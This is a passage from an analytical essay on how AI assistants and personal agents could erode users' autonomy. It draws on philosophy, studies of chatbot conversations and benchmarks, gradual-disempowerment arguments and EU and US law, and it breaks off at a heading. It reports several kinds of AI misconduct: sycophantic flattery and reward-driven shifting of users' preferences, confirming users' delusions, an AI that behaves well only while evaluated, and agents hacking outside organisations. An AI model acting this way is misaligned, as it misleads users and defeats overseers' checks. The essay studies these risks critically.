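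In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer, and under strong training a few flattering answers with very high rewards can outweigh many good corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, though this penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model already had.

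Sycophancy is also different from preference shift, and in some ways its opposite. A model that agrees with everything a user says leaves their wants unchanged or strengthens them. Someone who half intends to leave their job, for example, may become certain after an assistant praises the idea ten times. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each person wants, but warns of "preference laundering", a shift in which long use gradually turns the system's goals into the user's own. This risk remains largely theoretical for language models, because the experiments so far have been too short or have used simulated people.

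### Which preferences should count

A company that wanted to avoid harmful preference shifts would still have to decide which of a person's preferences its system should serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her current one.

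Now suppose the assistant has spent the intervening months soothing Alice's worries about her health, because this earned more approval than nagging her about vegetables. She is content with her diet and sincerely approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified when she made the first request.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a serious weakness in each.

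| Preferences the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those they had at the start | Can trap them in views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have developed without the system | Rules out improvements that the system could help with |
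| Those they have at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Those they have now, with no thought for later | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| All of them, so that no version of the person is worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

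A system that serves people's original preferences gains nothing by changing them, but it does have a reason to stop them from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing them. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows another problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

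The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as without that influence. A tutor that teaches a willing pupil to read might pass. In Bob's case, the system can pass only by doing nothing, because the two versions of him disagree about everything it could show him.

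More recent papers have restated the problem without solving it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that holds people to their past preferences will fit them less well as they and their society change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that researchers measure and govern AI's influence on how preferences form. That is sensible, but someone still has to say which influences are acceptable.

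How someone changed their mind may be a better guide than their preferences before or after the change. If Alice's doctor tells her that her health problems are over, she has a good reason to reconsider, and the assistant should order the fast food. If the assistant wore down her concern about her health because that raised its score, her new preference deserves less weight. Carroll and colleagues can't express this directly in their mathematics, which scores what happens to a person and not how their preferences change. They suggest extending it so that people can also judge the change.

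Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it. A friend would probably remember what Alice had asked for and ask her what had changed. An assistant could do the same, but after months of the assistant's reassurance, Alice might honestly say that she had simply stopped worrying. The best evidence of what changed her mind would then be the record of their conversations.

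## What control over daily life is and how its loss is measured

Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health, still chooses every meal herself. Nobody stops her from buying vegetables, and she would say that she runs her own life. Whether she has lost control depends on whether "control" means acting on values she endorses, having real options, being free from anyone's unchecked power, or feeling in charge. People can lose any one of these while keeping the other three, so a study that measures only one may miss the loss of another.

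### Acting on values one endorses

Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether people can do what they want. Autonomy concerns whether the wants that motivate them are really their own.

The best-known test of whether a want is someone's own comes from a 1971 paper on free will by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt called a wish about which desire to act on a "second-order volition". He wrote that a person exercises free will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions", as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The unwilling addict takes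 the drug anyway, so he lacks the will he wants. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire moves him.

Suppose a person wants to be someone who cooks, but their AI agent suggests a takeaway every evening and they accept. They have food they could cook, nobody would punish them for ignoring the suggestion, and each order feels like their own decision. But each evening they act on their desire for a takeaway, when they wish their desire to cook were stronger.

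Critics find it unclear what identifying with a desire requires. If acknowledging the desire is enough, an addict identifies with his craving whenever he admits to having it. If the person has to approve of the desire, an impatient man who dislikes his impatience isn't autonomous when he snaps at a waiter, which seems to excuse him too easily. Partly in response to such objections, Gerald Dworkin stopped requiring identification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. In his 1988 version, autonomy involves being able to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

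Manipulation is a more serious problem for Frankfurt's test, because whatever shaped a person's desires may also have shaped their opinion of those desires. Checking that opinion against a higher-level one doesn't solve the problem, since the higher-level opinion may have been shaped the same way. John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, therefore looks at how the person came to have the desire. Roughly, he asks whether they would have resisted the process if they had watched it happen and thought about it clearly.

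Alice passes Frankfurt's test because she is content to want fast food, but she probably fails Christman's because she would once have objected to the assistant's reassurance. Christman's test fits her case better, but it is harder to apply because it requires a record of how the desire formed and an answer to the hypothetical question of whether she would have objected to that process.

A usable test must also count most adults as autonomous, even though other people have influenced everyone's wants. The useful comparison is between the same person's autonomy with and without an agent.

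### Options, power and the feeling of control

A storm closes every road out of a village while one resident is happily reading at home. She can't leave, but she doesn't know this and had no plans to go anywhere. She has lost only options, since she is still doing what she values, feels in charge and is in nobody's power. Isaiah Berlin argued that losing options still matters, because if freedom were just getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave.

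Options are hard to count, because a thousand thrillers may give a filmgoer less choice than ten varied films. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and colleagues give each goal open to a person a value that reflects both its worth and the person's ability to achieve it, then add up the values. This total can rise even when the person loses options. In an invented example, concerts are worth 5 to someone, films 3 and cooking 2, for a total of 10. If an agent raises the value of films to 11 while the other two fall to zero, the total rises to 11, but the person has only one goal left. The researchers propose a penalty for lost options to catch such cases.

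The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the view that freedom means the absence of domination, which he defines as being subject to another's unchecked power. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but law and custom give him the power to stop her whenever he chooses. Pettit considers her unfree even when Torvald is in a good mood, because what she can do depends on his mood.

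A company that runs a personal agent may be in a similar position. It might be able to change overnight which shops the agent prefers, without the user knowing or having any say. If it never does, the user may keep their values, options and feeling of control, but they still depend on the company's goodwill. Laws, outside inspection and an easy way to leave would each limit that power. The storm is the opposite case because it removes options without dominating anyone. Mitelut and colleagues cite Pettit, but they describe non-domination as having several valuable goals to choose from, which leaves out the other person's power.

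The sense of agency is the feeling of being in control. According to the "comparator" theory that Mitelut and colleagues describe, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result. Daniel Wegner proposed that people also compare results with their conscious intentions. Experiments suggest that the feeling can arise while someone is still choosing, before there is a result to compare.

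These mechanisms are usually reliable, but they can be wrong. Someone who presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing may feel responsible when the lights change. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. People can also lose the feeling of control while they still have control. For example, someone who freely decides to move abroad may feel swept along by the paperwork.

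A good personal agent should easily give its user a sense of agency, the feeling of being in control. When the user asks for a table at seven and the agent books one, the result matches the request, even if the agent suggested going out. But most research on this feeling concerns simple actions whose effects follow within about a second. It is much less certain that the same mechanisms explain how much control people feel they have over a year of their lives.

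### Prediction without influence

In the first of four hard cases, a machine writes down every choice a woman will make each day and seals the list in an envelope that nobody opens. She does what she would have done without the machine. She acts on her own values, has the same options and feels in charge, and nobody has gained power over her.

Mitelut and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction could itself be a threat. They propose a "Turing-like test" in which an AI system predicts a person's future choices. If its accuracy exceeds some threshold, the system "can be said to preempt human agency". They give 30% as an example threshold but don't explain the figure. They propose the test mainly to raise questions, such as whether a perfect predictor would contain a copy of the person.

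No single accuracy threshold could work, because accuracy depends on how the test describes the choices. A random guess about whether someone will go out tonight is right half the time. Today's phone predictors would pass a test on the category of a user's next task but fail one on the details.

Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the choice doesn't depend on the prediction. If somebody changed the list in the envelope, the woman would still do the same things. People are also often predictable because they are in control. Friends can predict that an honest person will return a lost wallet, and someone who keeps to her plans is easier to predict than someone who drops them. A person who decided everything by rolling dice would get the best score on a measure that treated predictability as lost agency.

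A sceptic could reply that perfect prediction would show that the woman's choices were fixed in advance, so she never had any control. Brain scans that detect a choice early raise the same worry. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether fixed causes rule out free will, but if they do, the woman already lacked control before anyone built the machine.

A list that accurately predicts what a woman will do becomes dangerous when somebody else reads it. A seller who reads it can raise the price of what she is about to buy. An agent that orders her dinner before she has thought about it has pre-empted her, even if it orders what she would have chosen. Pettit would object even before anyone used the list, as soon as somebody could use it without her having any say. If the woman reads the list herself, she can choose to defy it. The worry that Mitelut and colleagues raise therefore makes most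 sense as one about what others could do with accurate predictions.

### The valet, the fox and the delegator

The other three cases are harder to judge, because each involves some influence on the person or some dependence on a helper.

| Case | Own values | Real options | Free from unchecked power | Feels in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice predicted, none influenced | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody can use the predictions | Yes |
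| A valet always guesses right | At first, but harder to tell later | Fewer as the employer forgets how to choose | Less so as the valet becomes indispensable | Probably |
| A user wants only what is on offer | Depends on how the wants formed | No | Depends on who controls the menu | Yes |
| A person delegates everything and can take it back | Yes, if they chose freely | Yes, if taking it back is practical | Yes, on the same condition | Probably |

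A valet lays out his employer's suits, orders his dinners and declines invitations for him, and on any given day the employer gets what he would have picked. The employer used to correct him now and then but hasn't needed to for years, and no longer makes any of these choices himself. The valet learned the employer's tastes from his choices and corrections, which have stopped. If those tastes change, or would have changed had the employer tried something new, neither of them will find out, so nobody can check whether the valet still guesses right.

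The employer may also forget how to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of autonomy require certain abilities, such as rational thought and self-control, as well as wants of one's own. Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want if they have satellite navigation. Forgetting how to match a tie to a suit is similar, but forgetting how to tell which friends one wants to see is much worse, because a helper who took over that task would be deciding what the employer cares about. A simple test would be to see how well the employer manages without the valet for a month.

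A user who comes to want only what is offered resembles the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adapted preferences, which change to fit what a person can get. People don't intend this change, which only relieves their disappointment. Elster contrasted them with people who use their own judgement and deliberately train themselves to be content with what they have, as a runner with a bad knee might take up swimming.

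Such a user will pass Frankfurt's test if they are happy with their wants, and will feel in charge because the agent always delivers what they want. But like Berlin's prisoner, they lack other options. Mitelut and colleagues' simulation shows how a user's options could narrow gradually, but it can't show whether a real user's tastes have adapted to the narrower range or matured. One way to find out is to restore the missing options. If a user who had "gone off" concerts becomes keen once the agent starts mentioning them, their tastes had probably adapted. If they go to several and still prefer films, their tastes have probably matured.

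The last person hands every decision to an agent but can take any of them back at any time. Chris Labash had such people in mind when he replied that users will still decide which decisions to hand over. Philosophers have argued for decades about an extreme version of this case. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, calls it the paradox of the willing slave or, in its feminist form, the deferential housewife. If autonomy depends only on how people make a choice, someone can autonomously choose a life of obedience. Writers such as Marina Oshana disagree, arguing that a person living under another's command doesn't govern their own life, however freely they entered it. But Oshana's view seems to deny that a contented nun or soldier can be autonomous. Walsh proposes judging autonomy over time, including the person's future, which leaves room for some deference.

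The delegator's case is much easier to judge than the slave's because the delegator can take decisions back. John Stuart Mill objected to selling oneself into slavery because the sale gives up all later freedom. The delegator hasn't done this, so on most theories they remain in control. But being able to take decisions back requires more than a button in the settings. Someone who hasn't paid a bill, planned a meal or answered a friend for five years may have the right to take over but no longer know how. They may also be unable to move the information their old agent holds about them to a rival agent. The delegator is then in the same position as the valet's employer, even though the contract hasn't changed.

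### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest study of lost control in real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which was in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. They call this risk disempowerment potential.

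A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. A conversation would be rated severe if the AI confirmed a user's claim that the government is plotting against them, if the user said they trust only the AI's ethical guidance, or if the user habitually handed over decisions in many parts of life.

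| Possible distortion | Severe cases | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 77,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 77,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users, though the researchers expect rates to vary a lot between companies. The estimate also counts conversations, not people, so one troubled user might account for several. According to Anthropic, mild forms are far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion.

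The risk depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, received complete messages with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and then came back for the next message. In another group, Claude told users that ordinary coincidences confirmed that people were spying on them. One severely dependent user asked whether to shower or eat first.

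Users usually sought this guidance, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and seldom questioned the reply. Anthropic concludes that the problem arises from people "voluntarily ceding" control and from Claude going along with it. This is much closer to the case of the valet than to that of an agent that secretly works for a cinema, except that Claude often hadn't learned what the user would have chosen.

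The rates describe potential harm, not confirmed harm, because a user who asks Claude to draft a difficult message may read it carefully and agree with every word before sending it. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers didn't interview users, so even these cases rest on what users told Claude.

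Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of harm are probably higher, because few people return to a conversation to complain about it. But errors by the rating software could also inflate the figures. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 5,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would make up about a quarter of the reported severe cases. The researchers report that more than 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

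The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above it when they had adopted a false belief. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore learn about some actions that users regretted, but not about false beliefs they still held. In the researchers' tests, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies overall.

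In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Both also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the trend. The rise began around the release of the Claude 4 models, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

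This study comes closest to treating control as acting on values one endorses. Sharma and colleagues also consider whether people's beliefs are accurate, because someone who sincerely follows their own values can still act disastrously on a delusion. They deliberately don't count deference or lost skills as disempowerment in themselves, and they leave the narrowing of people's options to future work. Because they examined each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether a user who first asked the AI to write one message was asking it to write all of them months later.

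### Testing the assistant instead of the user

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants behave in ways that should support people's agency, which they define as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored the replies of 25 models, starting each reply at ten points and deducting points for each fault.

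| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Gives an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, priority over an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
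| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, for example, a romantic partner | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the worst scores for avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1%. They tended to steer users back towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models scored highest for leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%), and xAI's scored lowest (17.8%). Models from all the companies typically expressed some hesitation, then recommended a decision anyway.

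Recent models asked clarifying questions much more often than most older ones, but scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90% for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for the Claude 4 models. The timing fits the rise that Sharma and colleagues found in users' conversations, although neither study shows that the new models caused it.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people score 900 of the replies. People agreed with one another only weakly, and o3 agreed with their average more closely than a typical person did. This suggests that o3 is a reasonable judge, but also that people don't share a clear idea of what supporting agency requires. For example, an expert who knows a question is vague may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. Someone who freely hands a decision to an assistant might object that its refusal to decide overrides their choice.

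The benchmark measures how the assistant behaves in a single reply, not whether users gain or lose control. An assistant could score well by asking many polite questions and still leave its user dependent on it. The test of value manipulation is most directly relevant to whether people can act on their own values, and the test of learning to whether they develop the abilities that autonomy requires. The researchers warn companies against training models to raise their scores, and recommend experiments on whether these behaviours help people.

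### Accepting answers without checking

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether people still use their own judgement when an AI answer is available. The most detailed are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The paper distinguishes cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem, from "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves.

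In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot. They did not know that it gave the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently defended the tempting wrong answer to others.

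In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They were also 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time.

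The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If it made no difference to people who didn't open it, it caused errors in roughly a quarter of the answers for which people consulted it, which is still a large effect. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer, so someone who thought hard about the puzzle and made the same mistake would count as having surrendered.

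People deferred to the chatbot less when they had a reason to be careful. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Daily life rarely provides such quick feedback, and someone who takes an agent's advice about a holiday can't check whether their own choice would have been better.

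Related studies have similar findings. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI led students to spend less time on maths problems and learn less from them. This is some evidence for the loss of skill in the valet's case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent accepted more of its advice, though the study can't show that the belief was the cause.

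These experiments measure whether people use an ability that autonomy requires. They use problems with correct answers, so they can't show whether people would give up their judgement about whom to marry or how to spend a Saturday. Shaw and Nave's confidence ratings come closest to measuring the sense of agency, but being sure that an answer is right is different from feeling that you produced it.

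### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured how much unchecked power companies gain over people who use personal agents. Researchers can't measure it from conversations alone, because a company can have this power without using it. They would have to find out who can change an agent's instructions, whether those people must tell the user, and who could stop them. They could also time how long a user takes to move to a rival company's agent with their memories and connected accounts intact.

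Little research outside simulations has examined people's real options. A researcher could randomly give some volunteers a personal agent for a year and record how many different shops, friends and activities everyone in the study tried. Everyone would then spend a month without an agent. If the agent's users had narrowed their habits and now returned to things they had dropped, the narrowing probably reflected what the agent had offered. Volunteers could also report each week how much they felt in charge, which would show whether that feeling falls when their options do.

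## Whether many small losses would add up, and what could stop them

If a personal agent keeps suggesting films, its user may gradually stop going to concerts, which is a small, personal loss. Suppose a concert hall sells 400 tickets a night and needs to sell 320 to stay open. If agents lead a quarter of the audience to do something else, the hall sells 300 tickets and eventually closes. The remaining concertgoers then lose their concerts too, even those who have never used an agent.

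Losses add up like this only when agents push people in the same direction. If half the agents in town pushed films and half pushed concerts, the hall would sell about as many tickets as before. Friends have different tastes, so their recommendations tend to cancel out. This may not happen with agents, because a few companies' models could run most of them, and the same sellers could pay all of those companies.

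### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could lose control in small steps. The paper gives two reasons why markets, governments and culture serve people, however imperfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and these institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

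Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they earn a living from it, and their customers can buy it because they are paid for their own work. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI systems did most work more cheaply than people, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

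Governments similarly depend on people. They need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. They also need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which rely on oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

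Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, recommend and read texts themselves, so a harmful idea could keep spreading without many human believers.

One institution may correct another, as when a government regulates companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers with AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and grow richer. Some remedies just move the problem. If a government shares out AI profits as a basic income, people can afford everyday purchases again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

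In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably and grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They describe a chain of plausible mechanisms but don't estimate how likely it is, and they assume that AI will eventually do nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people. If people keep an important share of that work, institutions will still need them.

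### What knowledge of intentions adds

The argument about gradual disempowerment requires only that companies and governments keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better. The AI systems don't have to infer intentions, manipulate anyone or have aims of their own. Someone who thinks digital twins are too inaccurate to matter could therefore still accept the argument. Proof that agents mislead shoppers also wouldn't establish that people are losing influence over governments.

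Knowledge of people's intentions would mainly make it harder for people to resist losing control. A boycott works because shoppers decide where to spend their money. If AI agents make that decision, a retailer has to please the companies behind the agents and can worry less about shoppers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. They also warn that AI systems could find and exploit psychological weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist.

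### Noticing and resisting

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People often organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China, so a loss of control everywhere at once seems unlikely.

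But the machine-breakers did not stop the machines. Jedlička thinks people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a political bloc to defend it against those it has displaced. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder as AI companies gain more money to shape policy and opinion. History supports Jedlička's claim that people will fight back, but it is a much less clear guide to whether they will win.

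Giving up a personal agent is easier than stopping a power loom, since the user can cancel. The experiments on companion apps support this objection, because emotional pressure made people more inclined to quit. But people react only to pressure they notice, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. Quitting may also become harder as agents spread. If friends' agents arrange dinners with one another, someone without an agent may miss the invitation.

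### Slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Regulation, professional norms and inertia slow this change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags far behind invention in fields where safety matters. This is a good reason to doubt that courts and ministries will soon run without people.

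The reply is weaker for personal agents because users can connect one to their email without anyone's approval. OpenAI took only about two months to offer dots on a cheaper plan. Slow adoption may not preserve people's skills either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once companies expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train people for it, even if AI can't do it yet.

Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform to cope, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about how much time there is and what to do with it.

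### Assistants that check each other

A user who distrusts one assistant can ask another. Suppose each has a 20% chance of leaving out the best offer. If their omissions are independent, both will leave it out only 4% of the time. But if both leave it out because the same sellers pay both companies, the figure could be close to 20%. Rival assistants therefore protect users best when their makers earn money in different ways and train their models separately.

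Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues propose a version of this idea in which AI delegates would faithfully argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. Such a delegate would have to know its user's intentions very well, so it could do a lot of damage if it served someone else.

Competition could also make preference shift worse. If companies compete for users' approval, an assistant that makes its users easier to please may win customers from one that challenges them.

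### Earlier false alarms

People have worried before about advertisements that could read their minds. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that boasted it could target voters by personality, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and that some of its staff doubted its public claims. Also in 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections.

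Some commercial advertising has also had little effect. When eBay stopped buying search advertisements for its own name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked on them reached the site through ordinary links instead. The advertisements were shown to people who were already going to visit, and those visits were wrongly credited to the advertising.

This record is a good reason to doubt companies' claims about how well they can steer people. Research on AI persuasion partly supports that doubt, since using personal information has made political arguments little more persuasive. But an advertisement is only one of many things a person sees, while an agent can choose everything on a shortlist. The weak influence of advertisements is therefore poor evidence that agents will have little influence, especially since a chatbot strongly steered purchases in the e-book experiment.

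### Which objections meet which worry

These objections best answer the worry about companies, because companies lose money when customers leave. They are less convincing when the steering is subtle, users pay nothing, and every company earns money from the same sellers.

Most of these replies do little to address an AI system with aims of its own. Such a system would have a reason to behave well whenever people might notice bad behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), for example, describe a system that learns to recognise when it is under evaluation and pauses its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. Assistants from rival companies might expose it, but copies of the same model might share its aim. The history of advertising has almost no bearing on this worry. Slow adoption helps more, since a system that controls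 very little can't do much damage. The best reply is still that there is little evidence that current systems have such aims.

### What European law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. As the European Commission explains, the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. A company or other organisation sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
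2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques substantially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The European Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques from human feedback. The ban also covers pressure that people notice but can't resist, which many philosophical definitions of manipulation leave out. An agent that had learned to wait until its user was exhausted could therefore meet the second and third conditions, even if its maker had never planned this.

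The fourth condition excludes most of the losses that might add up. The European Commission considers cumulative effects and the number of people affected, but it also says the effect on each individual must be material and significant. If an agent costs each of a million people €15, the total is €15 million, yet the ban probably doesn't apply. A person who loses €15 every week for ten years loses €7,800. That loss is more likely to count, but someone would have to trace all those purchases to the agent.

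A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and it also applies only when the harm is significant. It might stop an agent from pushing ruinous loans on someone deep in debt, but it would not protect someone who is just tired, or who has few alternatives to tonight's film because they have already hired a babysitter.

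Breaking the newest ban in Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The manipulation ban carries the same maximum fine. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model. It also accepts complaints from the public and from whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news service Yicai. National enforcement is further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the European Commission which office would be their point of contact.

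Enforcement has so far focused on other problems. In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. No published case appears to involve a personal agent that manipulated its user.

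### State laws in America

Some American states have passed narrower laws. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, adds protection for children, and lets injured users sue. These laws address the most urgent dangers of companion apps, but neither generally forbids a companion from making an adult feel guilty about saying goodbye. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted some techniques for keeping people in the chat, but legislators removed that part.

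New York also requires many sellers to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The cinema customer charged 17 for a ticket would see this notice and might look elsewhere. But the cinema doesn't have to disclose that most people pay 12, and it may still charge the higher price. If most shops displayed the notice, shoppers would probably learn to ignore it.

### A duty of loyalty

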